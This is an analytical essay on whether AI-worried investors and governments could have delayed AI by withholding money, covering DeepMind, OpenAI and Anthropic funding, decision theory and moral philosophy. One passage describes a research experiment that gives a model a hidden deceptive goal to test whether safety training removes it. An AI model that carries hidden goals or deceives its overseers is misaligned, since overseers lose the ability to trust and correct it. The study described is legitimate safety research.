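Founders Fund has changed its mind about investing in expensive, mainstream AI. Kruppa reports in *Founders Fund Shifts From Caution to Concentrated Bets on AI* that the firm is now making a few very large investments, including one in OpenAI.

### What would the field have lost without DeepMind?

Even if Thiel's refusal had ended DeepMind in 2010, others were already working on the technology. Google started its own research group, Google Brain, in 2011. In June 2012 the group described a neural network, running on 16,000 processor cores, that had learned to recognise cats from unlabelled YouTube images. (A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of millions of connections.) A few months later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin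 with a network called AlexNet. They had trained it in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

AlexNet is evidence that investors could not have stopped modern AI in 2012, because it needed so little investment. After it won the ImageNet competition, companies competed to fund more such work. That December, the three researchers behind it auctioned their tiny company, and Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind all bid. Google won with $44 million. DeepMind, which could offer little except its own shares, dropped out early.

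DeepMind did make a difference in its own specialty, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. According to tianpan.co, researchers had tried combining this with neural networks before, but training often became unstable. One reason was that successive frames of a game look almost the same, so the network overwrote what it had just learned. DeepMind's researchers stored the program's experiences and trained it on a random selection of them. In 2013 one program, given only the pixels on the screen and the score, learned seven Atari games. It outperformed earlier methods at six and expert players at three.

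Three years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, about ten years before experts had expected a computer to do so, according to Hodson. But that overstates how far DeepMind advanced the field, because the experts may have been wrong. Facebook was also building a Go program with similar neural networks at the time, though it was much weaker. Without DeepMind, this kind of AI might have come two to five years later.

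DeepMind contributed less to the systems behind today's chatbots. These are large language models, neural networks trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. Most of them use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. *Book review* notes that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much making these models bigger would improve them, and so it fell behind. DeepMind's absence would have delayed this line of research by perhaps a year at most.

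One large qualification is that Google's purchase of DeepMind was among the reasons for starting OpenAI. Musk was bitter about losing the company to Page. He and Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board in 2015, heard its plans, and then backed a competitor, which Hassabis regarded as a double-cross. If Thiel had said no in 2010 and DeepMind had failed, Musk would have had less to be angry about and might not have funded a rival. This is probably the best argument that an early refusal could have had a large effect, although the effect would have depended on a feud that no investor could have foreseen. Google would also still have had Google Brain, which was enough to worry some of OpenAI's other founders.

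### OpenAI's missing billion

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up programme Y Combinator, had made the displacement argument to Musk in an email in May 2015. He thought that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, somebody other than Google should do it first. OpenAI launched that December as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion committed by backers including Musk, Altman, Hoffman, Thiel and Amazon's cloud computing business.

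The $1 billion figure was partly for show. Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had first planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them by email that they needed a much bigger number to avoid sounding hopeless next to Google and Facebook, and that he would cover whatever the others didn't provide. OpenAI's donors gave about $130 million over several years. OpenAI says less than $45 million of that came from Musk.

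OpenAI received some $870 million less than the $1 billion it was promised, but that doesn't mean it did $870 million less research. When it announced the funding, it said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. In 2017 it spent roughly $30 million, about a quarter of it on cloud computing, while DeepMind spent more than ten times as much. The shortfall began to limit OpenAI only when its leaders decided they needed far more computing power.

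Musk later sued, accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had given them money, and *Musk v. OpenAI* came to trial in 2026. The lawsuit made public emails that show what the founders did when their biggest donor stopped paying. These emails are better evidence than any verdict of whether OpenAI would have found other funders, because the legal dispute was about what the founders had promised one another.

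By the middle of 2017 Musk and the other founders agreed that donations would not be enough and that OpenAI needed a profit-making arm, but they disagreed about who would run it. OpenAI says that Musk wanted a majority of the shares, control of the board and the job of chief executive, and that he withheld his funding during the argument. Hoffman then covered salaries and other running costs. OpenAI is not a neutral source, but if its account is right, Hoffman replaced the money Musk withheld within months, and the replacement rate over that short period was close to 1.

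The founders also considered selling a new cryptocurrency to the public, which Musk thought would destroy OpenAI's credibility. He preferred to attach OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, and pay for the research with Tesla's income. The other founders said no, and he left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote to them that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, and that OpenAI should give up unless it could get billions a year immediately.

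Musk was the most important of OpenAI's early donors, and he thought it would fail without him. OpenAI did need as much money as he expected, but it was able to raise it elsewhere. Musk also put his own money back into the field when he founded a rival, xAI, in 2023.

Another early funder had a different main aim, which was to influence how OpenAI approached safety. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, took a seat on OpenAI's board. The foundation said it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher who advised the foundation.

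The grant was $10 million a year, about a third of what OpenAI spent in 2017, so refusing it would have mattered. But OpenAI's other backers had billions of dollars between them, and most had given only a small part of what they had promised. Around that time, Hoffman also showed that he would step in when cash ran short. The foundation could not have stopped OpenAI by refusing. It would probably have delayed OpenAI by a few months at most, and it would have given up its board seat and whatever influence came with it.

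### Why Microsoft paid

In March 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm. Its investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Hoffman's charitable foundation and the venture firm Khosla Ventures, which put in $50 million, both invested before Microsoft did.

OpenAI had by then built GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has since recalled that Bill Gates, the company's co-founder and still an adviser to it, told him that investing $1 billion in OpenAI would waste the money. OpenAI gave a demonstration in April 2019, and Microsoft announced the investment in July. In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing and its preferred partner for turning the research into products.

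Gates's doubts show that a refusal was possible. If Nadella had shared them, OpenAI might have gone without its largest investment. But concern about Google's lead changed minds too, along with the demonstration. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella and Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft trailed Google. Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce one of Google's language models because its computer systems weren't good enough. Nadella replied that this was why he wanted to do the deal. The email became public through the US government's competition case against Google.

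Microsoft invested in OpenAI largely because a competitor was ahead. That would still have been true if OpenAI's other backers had refused on principle to invest, and their refusal might have let Microsoft in sooner or on terms better for Microsoft. Much the same thing had happened at DeepMind six years earlier, when early backers dropped out or provided too little money and the laboratory turned to a company with far more money and a commercial use for its work.

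### Would anyone else have paid for bigger models?

Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, claims that before ChatGPT no other company or investor would have paid to scale up AI as OpenAI did. Scaling here means training much larger models with much more data and computing power, in the expectation that they will improve. If she is right, OpenAI's few backers could have prevented the present boom, or at least delayed it for a long time.

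A good deal of evidence supports her view. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2. Nobody else had made such a jump, and many researchers thought it a crude way to do science. *Book review* quotes Mallaby as saying that Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as all brute force and no intelligence. Google had more computers than anyone and employed the researchers who invented the transformer, but it still did not build GPT-3. The history of penicillin suggests that a company can be able to pay for something and never think of doing so.

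But several companies were using their own revenue to develop large language models. In 2019 Nvidia trained one more than five times the size of GPT-2. In February 2020, three months before GPT-3, Microsoft's own researchers trained one with 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), a tenth as many as GPT-3. Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and announced a much larger successor, LaMDA, in 2021. DeepMind had trained a model bigger than GPT-3 by the end of 2020, although it waited a year to publish it.

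Hao could fairly reply that the developers of these models were following OpenAI, since all of the models came after GPT-2 and the largest came after GPT-3. The same goes for the investors who put about $700 million into Anthropic before ChatGPT appeared, because Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3 at OpenAI and could point to it. It is therefore hard to say how much would have happened without OpenAI. Still, Meena and Microsoft's model were well under way before anyone outside OpenAI had seen GPT-3, and a company whose models had improved as they grew from one billion parameters to 17 billion had an obvious reason to build a larger one.

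Cost is a bigger problem for her claim. An outside estimate put the computing for GPT-3's final training run at about $4.6 million. The full cost was certainly several times that, because the estimate leaves out salaries, experiments and failed attempts, but Khosla's $50 million alone could probably have paid for it. Microsoft's money was much more necessary for GPT-4, which Altman said cost more than $100 million to train, but by then OpenAI had GPT-3 to show other investors.

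Both positions imply a delay, and it is possible to estimate roughly how long. Suppose first that Hao is right, and that without OpenAI no company or investor would have paid millions of dollars for a training run. Somebody would still have built a similar model once it was cheap enough for a university or an ordinary research grant, say at a tenth of the price. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years. If only the chips improved, the price would take about eight years to fall to a tenth:

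2.5 years × log₂(10) ≈ 8.3 years

Epoch AI has also estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. Combining the two gives 0.4 + 1.5 = 1.9 halvings of the price a year, so the price falls to a tenth in about 21 months. It would surely have fallen more slowly without OpenAI, because much of the improvement in methods came from people who were excited by large models. Hao's claim therefore implies a delay of between two and eight years for something like GPT-3, and four or five seems a sensible middle.

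If Google and the others were close, the delay is much shorter. They might have reached a model like GPT-3 six months to two years later than OpenAI did. A popular chatbot could have been delayed longer, because Google kept LaMDA from the public, partly out of concern for its reputation. *Book review* says that AI companies were generally cautious about releases at the time, and that OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Without that rush, the public might have first used such a system one to three years later than it did.

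The second estimate is more convincing, mainly because Google didn't need anyone's permission to spend its own money. Hao is probably right that OpenAI's leaders were unusually willing to commit everything to building larger models, and that nobody would have matched them in 2019. Her claim is weaker for 2021 or 2022, when training a model like GPT-3 had become cheaper and several companies had seen for themselves that larger models worked better.

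A delay of one to three years would have moved ChatGPT's release to between late 2023 and late 2025. But Musk, Hoffman, Khosla and Microsoft would all have had to refuse to fund OpenAI before 2020. Hoffman and Khosla invested because they liked the project, and Microsoft invested because it was afraid of Google. Musk did stop paying, but he did so because he couldn't be in charge.

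## Should investors worried about AI have refused to fund Anthropic?

Several of Anthropic's first backers were afraid of AI, and they invested anyway.

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly because they thought it took safety too lightly. By May 2021 they had raised a $124 million Series A led by Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had earlier owned about 1% of DeepMind. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested. The company's stated aim was to build AI systems that people could trust, interpret and steer (Pokk, 2021, *Jaan Tallinn vedas 124 miljoni dollari suurust investeerimisringi*).

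Reports differ on Anthropic's valuation when the investors bought in. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* estimates $461 million, while Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) gives $623 million. Under either figure, the investors got roughly a fifth or a quarter of the company.

At least half of the $124 million Series A came from investors other than Tallinn. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, citing Forbes, puts his total investment at about $60 million across this round and the next. Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic* wrongly says he supplied the whole $124 million.

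The next round, in 2022, was much larger, at $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, supplied $500 million of it and received non-voting shares. Tallinn has pointed out that FTX invested when Anthropic was already well on its way, though people sometimes list Bankman-Fried among the founding investors. FTX provided about 70% of all the money Anthropic raised before ChatGPT was released. Bankman-Fried was then a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. According to Rzeczpospolita, people in the movement supplied much of Anthropic's early capital.

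### Why a worried investor might say yes

Anthropic's founders argued that a company couldn't lead on safety by writing papers alone and had to build models close to the best in the world, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. In one experiment Vox describes, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted to give a version of Claude the secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and then see whether standard safety training removed the deception. A laboratory with only weak models couldn't learn much from such a test, because those models can't deceive people very well.

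Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy Anthropic's safety practices to keep their customers and staff. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that he still hoped the company's size would help him influence the industry. But a company can only influence the industry if it keeps up with its rivals. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has said that staying out of the race would finish Anthropic as a business. Investors who accepted the founders' reasoning in 2021 were therefore agreeing to fund another competitor.

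In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Tallinn said his own philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care". This is the displacement argument. If Anthropic was going to raise $124 million from somebody, he wanted it to come from someone who shared his worries.

He has since defended the investment in online discussions. His critics usually imply that without his investment AI would not happen, or would happen much more slowly, and he thinks they are wrong. In most alternative histories he can imagine, venture funds back Anthropic from the start. He describes his policy roughly as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He adds that the policy works as a hedge, because his shares are worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work most needs money.

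The displacement argument has two weaknesses even if Tallinn is right about the venture funds. First, the displaced investor may put her money into another AI company, in which case the careful investor has added to the field's funds without removing any careless money. Second, displacement may not last. Investors who shared Tallinn's worries supplied most of Anthropic's money for about two years. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, its administrators had to repay its customers, and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever* reports that they sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer was a company tied to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. By then, Anthropic was also raising billions from Google, Amazon and venture funds.

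### Would anyone else have paid?

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, which trains new researchers, argued in 2025 that Anthropic's founders had sped up AI while claiming to make it safer, and that people worried about AI should have worked together to keep another AGI company from getting started. He suggested that launching Anthropic would have been harder if Tallinn and Moskovitz had refused to invest.

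Tallinn replied that the founders would certainly have raised an equivalent amount, perhaps at a better valuation. He thought they took his money because they didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to heavily influence their early strategy. Ellen then accepted that venture funds would probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars.

Tallinn may have conceded too much. The best comparisons are other young companies with well-known researchers and no product. Cohere, whose co-founder Aidan Gomez helped invent the transformer, raised $40 million from venture funds in September 2021. Adept, founded by a former OpenAI vice-president and two more of the transformer's inventors, raised $65 million in the spring of 2022. These deals support Tallinn's claim that venture funds were interested, but the sums were roughly a third to a half of Anthropic's Series A. Amodei's team had built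 GPT-3 and could probably have asked for more. If every investor who feared AI had refused in 2021, Anthropic might have started with $50 million to $100 million.

FTX would have been much harder to replace. Few investors were putting $500 million into AI companies without products in early 2022, and technology shares were already falling. Google's $300 million investment, mentioned by Semafor, came after ChatGPT's release. Without FTX, Anthropic would probably have had to train smaller models for most of a year or sell itself to a company with its own computers. So Bankman-Fried was probably the early funder with the most power to hold Anthropic back. He gets much less attention than Tallinn in this argument because his reputation is damaged for other reasons.

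Ellen's stronger argument is that Anthropic could have lost a large part of its support if the whole safety community had treated it as a danger. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours was recommending Anthropic to talented engineers, and researchers who wanted to prevent a catastrophe could work at the company without feeling that they had changed sides. A venture fund could have replaced the money from worried investors, but its investment would not have reassured those recruits.

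Tallinn accepts that pointing to investors who shared their aims may have helped the founders recruit at first, though he isn't sure. His comments in April 2026 seem to support Ellen's point more strongly. He told the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu that leaders who acknowledge the dangers of AI have more legitimacy with their staff, and that leaders who dismiss those dangers find it harder to hire. He cited the huge sums Mark Zuckerberg has paid for researchers as some evidence. If a reputation for caution helps that much with hiring, the people who can grant or withhold it have some power over a young laboratory.

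Their power had limits in Anthropic's case. The founders had known many of their first recruits for years, and the chance to work with the people who built GPT-3 was a strong attraction. Ellen admits that a hostile safety community would also have had less influence on what Anthropic did next. A refusal by everyone to provide money or recruits might have delayed the company by a year or so, but it is very unlikely to have prevented Anthropic from being built.

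Delaying Anthropic by a year could still have mattered by changing what its competitors did. If OpenAI really did rush out ChatGPT because of a false rumour about Anthropic, ChatGPT might have come out later had Anthropic been smaller and slower. Tallinn recognised the danger of adding a competitor when he invested. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation". He told Hsu that Demis Hassabis had planned for DeepMind to build up a comfortable lead and then stop, using the time to make AI safer. According to Tallinn, this plan no longer worked once OpenAI existed, followed by Anthropic and xAI. He didn't draw the conclusion himself, but by his account he had helped fund one of the companies that undermined the plan.

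### Do the profits justify the investment?

Tallinn's stake was worth $15.6 billion at the price Anthropic set for its IPO, about 260 times what he paid, according to CzechCrunch. He told Hsu that the world spends roughly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and probably less than $1 billion on making AI safe. If the stake's value and his estimate of safety spending are about right, his shares could pay for all of the world's safety work at its current level for at least fifteen years.

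This is a powerful argument for investing, and it gets stronger as the replacement rate rises. If a venture fund would have supplied the same $60 million, Tallinn's refusal would have cost Anthropic almost nothing, and the fund's investors would have collected the $15.6 billion instead.

It relies heavily on hindsight, though. NDTV Profit reports that, according to people familiar with the investment, Tallinn didn't expect Anthropic to become profitable. He could still have thought there was a small chance of an enormous return, as most investors in start-ups do, but he can't have been counting on it. And $60 million would have funded a lot of safety research if he had given it directly to researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme he supports, gave out $16 million in 2022.

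Money from investing in AI companies may also arrive too late. Tallinn has said his policy doesn't work well if dangerous AI arrives very soon, because he can't easily sell shares in private companies. He still can't sell his Anthropic shares, since the IPO's terms bar earlier shareholders from selling for several months. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the IPO price, but KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their stock until the spring of 2027. If safety research funding was most useful before companies built very capable systems, much of this money will come after that point.

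The money may also be hard to spend well. Tallinn told Hsu that much of the technical research on safety has ended up making AI more capable. Teaching a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it easier to control but also easier to sell. A donor with $15 billion could therefore fund a lot of work that speeds up the AI development he is worried about. Still, a fortune of this size only has to do a little good per dollar to outweigh the few million dollars that Anthropic would have lost if Tallinn alone had refused to invest.

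### What influence did the investors get?

An investor who takes the place of a careless one presumably hopes to change what the company does with the money. According to CzechCrunch, Tallinn once told Äripäev that he invested in AI companies so that he could be there and talk to people.

He chose not to sit on Anthropic's board. He told Hsu that he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded that campaigns on the dangers of AI. He wanted someone he trusted to have a seat, and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's research institute who was working at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser joined the board and left in 2024.

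In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. Anthropic didn't sign it. Jack Clark, a co-founder, told Semafor that the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn was disappointed with all the laboratories he had funded. "Plan A failed," he said, because their leaders were privately worried but publicly avoided any step to address the problem. He still thought Anthropic was far more careful than the others, but he wasn't sure that it or anyone else should be doing such work.

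The letter was a hard test of an investor's influence, because a company that paused alone would have fallen behind, and hardly any other company in Anthropic's position signed either. Anthropic's decision a year earlier is a better sign that patient investors had some effect. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research, though it could have released it months before ChatGPT. Investors who wanted a quick return might well have pushed for a launch, and the boom could then have begun in the summer of 2022. But nobody has shown that Tallinn or Moskovitz influenced the decision. The founders may have had their own reasons, and perhaps would have done the same with any investors.

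The same doubt applies to Anthropic's unusual corporate structure. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public good against shareholders' interests. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, can elect most of the board. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the founders wanted to develop AI without having to cut corners for profit. If they had needed cautious early investors to set up this structure, that would be a good argument for having invested, but Anthropic created the trust's special shares in 2023, as it closed a round led by the venture firm Spark Capital, so ordinary investors were evidently willing to accept them. However, by 2023 the founders had a working chatbot and could insist on more than they could have in 2021.

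Outside shareholders have very little control now. They hold 49.9% of the votes on general matters, while a company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* adds that strategic partners hold shares with minimal voting rights. This protects the founders both from investors who care only about profit and from investors like Tallinn. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

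Tallinn doesn't claim to have much influence either. Hsu asked him whether he had played a part in Anthropic's decision in 2026 to hold back Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. He said he hadn't, at least not directly. He explained that each stakeholder has less influence as the company grows, and that events move too fast to follow from Estonia. He doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

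He was still pleased about Mythos, which he called the first serious counterexample to his belief that AI companies wouldn't restrain themselves. He hopes that one company's caution will relieve the pressure on the others. Such restraint is close to what Anthropic's founders promised in 2021, and it is the best evidence so far that people who fear AI may have gained something from the company's existence. But it came five years after the investment, from a company that, on Mowshowitz's reading of its IPO filing, declines to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

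### Why Wei Dai declined

Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose proposal for digital money influenced Bitcoin, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He has written about the dangers of AI for many years. He declined mainly because he didn't want to signal that he approved of Anthropic's plans and its views on safety. He also didn't want to take part in something that he thought increased the risk of human extinction, and he worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said in Anthropic's favour.

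All three of Dai's reasons would have been just as good even if he had known for certain that a venture fund would take his place. This makes his position much easier to defend than a claim to have slowed AI down, but it also means his refusal may have done nothing for anyone else. He didn't announce it in 2021, so it can't have discouraged other investors or warned recruits.

The worry about bias looks well founded in Tallinn's case, at least judging by the size of his stake. Forbes puts his fortune at a little over $20 billion, so about three-quarters of it is in Anthropic. He turned down a board seat to avoid a conflict of interest, but a stake this large is surely a bigger conflict. Still, he continues to call for a strict worldwide limit on training AI models, which could cost him billions of dollars, and his criticisms of the industry haven't become noticeably milder as his shares have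 risen. It is harder to tell whether the stake affects his opinion that Anthropic is the most careful of the laboratories, since plenty of people without shares have thought so too.

Someone later asked Dai whether he regretted missing a return of about 350 times, given how much good he could have done with the money. He said he didn't, partly because he struggles to find people and projects he is confident won't do more harm than good. When Yudkowsky's institute was trying to build a safe AI itself, for example, he thought it should be pushing for a halt instead. Now that it is, he worries that it focuses too much on one kind of danger and is overconfident. He has often regretted trying to direct money to others. He would invest in order to donate only if that were clearly good on balance, and he doesn't think it is.

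That is a high standard, and a donor who always applied it would rarely give anything away. But it shows a gap in the argument from profits. A larger fortune helps only if its owner knows how to use it well, and Tallinn himself says people who fund AI safety can be much surer of having an effect than of having a good one.

### One investor's act or everyone's policy?

Tallinn judged his investment by what would happen if he alone refused. His critics object that many investors could reason the same way, and each would conclude that refusing was pointless. Tallinn described this as a fair criticism from the perspective of functional decision theory.

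Most people judge a choice by what it causes. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, people should instead choose as though they were deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. If two people who think exactly alike face the same choice, they will choose alike, so each should compare what happens if both say yes with what happens if both say no.

In a made-up case, ten investors each plan to put $10 million into a company. If one refuses, venture funds supply $9 million of the gap, and the company loses only $1 million. But the venture funds are willing to invest only so much, and if all ten refuse, they supply just $40 million of the missing $100 million. The company then loses $60 million, or $6 million per refusal. The effect per refusal is therefore six times as large when an investor considers a policy of all ten refusing as when she considers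 only her own refusal.

Dai's reply deserves some weight because he invented updateless decision theory, an important forerunner of the theory. He doesn't think anyone knows how to apply such theories to people yet, and his best guess is that human choices have very little of the logical connection the argument depends on. Investors differ in their attitudes to risk, willingness to give money away, moral views and opinions of other people's intentions. Perhaps only exact copies of you would make choices that are logically connected to yours. In the made-up case, suppose one investor's decision to refuse raises the chance that each of the other nine will refuse by two percentage points. She should then expect 0.18 extra refusals, so considering the policy rather than just her own choice adds very little.

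Tallinn answered that he uses the theory's name loosely, to mean the habit of thinking about policies that would suit people like him, and that he counts Dai as one of those people. But the two men illustrate Dai's point, since they had read the same arguments and shared many of the same fears, yet only one invested. Another participant in the discussion objected that if an investor refuses only because of functional decision theory, she can infer nothing from her choice about investors who have never heard of it, and they will go on investing as before.

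The choices of Anthropic's backers were related in more ordinary ways. Moskovitz invested on the advice of Holden Karnofsky, according to Ellen. Karnofsky had overseen Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president. Tallinn talked to Soares and Yudkowsky before he invested. People who share friends and advisers can persuade one another, and a public refusal by one of them can change what the others do. Ellen's proposal that the whole community should refuse requires only this kind of cause and effect.

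The displacement argument is also harder to defend as a general policy, because anyone who considers himself more careful than the current leaders should then start or fund a competitor. Musk and Altman followed this reasoning when they founded OpenAI because they distrusted Google, and Amodei and his colleagues followed it when they left OpenAI. Each decision may have looked sensible by itself, but together they turned one well-funded AGI laboratory into three. Nearly everyone in the field also seems to believe he is unusually careful, so the belief is poor evidence that he is.

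### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). In one of his examples, a scientist considers a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks such research is bad, but believes somebody else will take the job if he doesn't.

People often confuse this with the excuse that their own contribution is too small to matter, which Glover answers with a story. A hundred armed bandits find a hundred villagers about to eat, each with a bowl of a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bowl. The next week the bandits have scruples, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, yet they all go hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, even if nobody can detect his part. By this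 reasoning, Tallinn is responsible for about 8.5% of whatever good or harm came from Anthropic's first $704 million, since he supplied about $60 million of it.

The bandit story doesn't show whether to refuse when someone else would take your place. If a hundred-and-first bandit is waiting to replace anyone who drops out, the villagers lose the same number of beans whatever one bandit decides. Glover judged acts by their consequences, and he accepted that refusing then loses its main effect, leaving only side effects such as the example it sets for others. He also discussed Alexander Solzhenitsyn's principle that lies may come into the world, but not through me, and did not think it could justify refusing whatever the consequences.

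Bernard Williams had defended something nearer to Solzhenitsyn's view two years earlier. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. If George declines, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with much more zeal. This is almost exactly the displacement argument, and someone who counts only consequences will probably tell George to accept. Williams objected that George's opposition to such weapons is one of the commitments that make him who he is, and that it is absurd to expect him to set it aside because of what another man would do. Dai's wish not to take part in raising the risk is the same kind of refusal.

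In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither killer made a difference, because the victim would have died anyway, but both did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. This works well against investors in the same funding round who each point to the others as an excuse. It is less clear what it implies about Tallinn's excuse, because the venture funds that might have replaced him in 2021 hadn't acted yet, and he only believed that they would.

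Investors can't be certain that someone else would replace their money, and when the stakes are very high even a small doubt matters. Suppose that funding Anthropic raised the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, and that other investors would have replaced the money nine times out of ten. Refusing would then have lowered the chance by a hundredth of a point, which, with about 8 billion people alive, is equivalent to saving 800,000 lives. But if funding Anthropic made extinction less likely by the same tenth of a point, refusing would have been equivalent to losing 800,000 lives. The excuse that someone else would have invested makes both numbers smaller, but it doesn't help an investor work out which one applies.

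Tallinn says that a world in which he declined to invest doesn't look obviously better to him. He is probably right about his own $60 million, since his refusal would hardly have affected Anthropic and would have left him with far less to give away. A joint refusal that included FTX is harder to judge. It could have removed a competitor from the race for most of 2022, but it could also have meant losing the laboratory that later held back Mythos.

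## Have governments stopped technologies by cutting off their money?

Governments fund a lot of research that no company would, and occasionally a government publicly decides to stop. These decisions are easier to study than most investors' refusals because historians can see who withdrew the money, why, and what happened over the following decades. But governments can also ban a technology, and it is easy to mistake the effects of a ban for the effects of withholding money.

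### Britain gives up on AI

In the early 1970s researchers were asking Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, for more and more money for AI. The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who specialised in fluids and had no expertise in AI, whether the field deserved it. Agar found in *What is science for?* (2020) that Lighthill spent 39 days on the work and charged £491.40.

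Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain. He opposed funding research that tried to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence, such as work on all-purpose robots. One of his objections was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program has to check multiplies with every step. If a program chooses among ten actions at each step, it has to check a million sequences to plan six steps ahead and a billion to plan nine. A computer a thousand times faster therefore lets it plan only three steps further.

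The council published Lighthill's report in 1973 as an independent opinion, but Agar shows that it had steered him. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, goes further and says the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important in the country. Lighthill also believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. He and the council refused to fund the work because they thought it wasn't making progress, not because they feared AI.

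British funders lost confidence in AI for almost ten years, according to a note published with the *Lighthill 1973 Report*. Wikipedia's *AI winter* lists Essex and Sussex among the universities that continued AI research, so its claim that the report led to the complete dismantling of AI research in England is an exaggeration.

Some people who couldn't get funding in Britain took their ideas elsewhere. Geoffrey Hinton, who later helped to build AlexNet, was a doctoral student of Christopher Longuet-Higgins, whose work in Edinburgh is the subject of *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025). Hinton struggled to get funding in Britain after his doctorate and moved to California. The refusal to fund such work probably harmed Britain far more than it held back AI.

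### America's smaller cuts

The United States put much more money into AI, and most of it came from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, later called DARPA. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the military from funding basic research without a direct military use. DARPA's managers started asking for more reports and quicker results. But the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) says that the money for the three main university laboratories hardly fell.

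Communications of the ACM disputes the common description of 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse. The AI group of the main American society for computer scientists grew from 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Joining the group costs much less than running a research project, so this growth is better evidence of interest than of funding. It does show that cutting funding to a few famous laboratories didn't drive people away from the subject.

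Some areas did lose most of their American funding, including machine translation after a government committee published a damning report on it in 1966. Canada and the European Commission were funding translation systems again by the mid-1970s, and IBM researchers revived the American work with statistical methods around 1990. The American work was delayed by more than twenty years, though the early methods were poor and might have failed even with more money.

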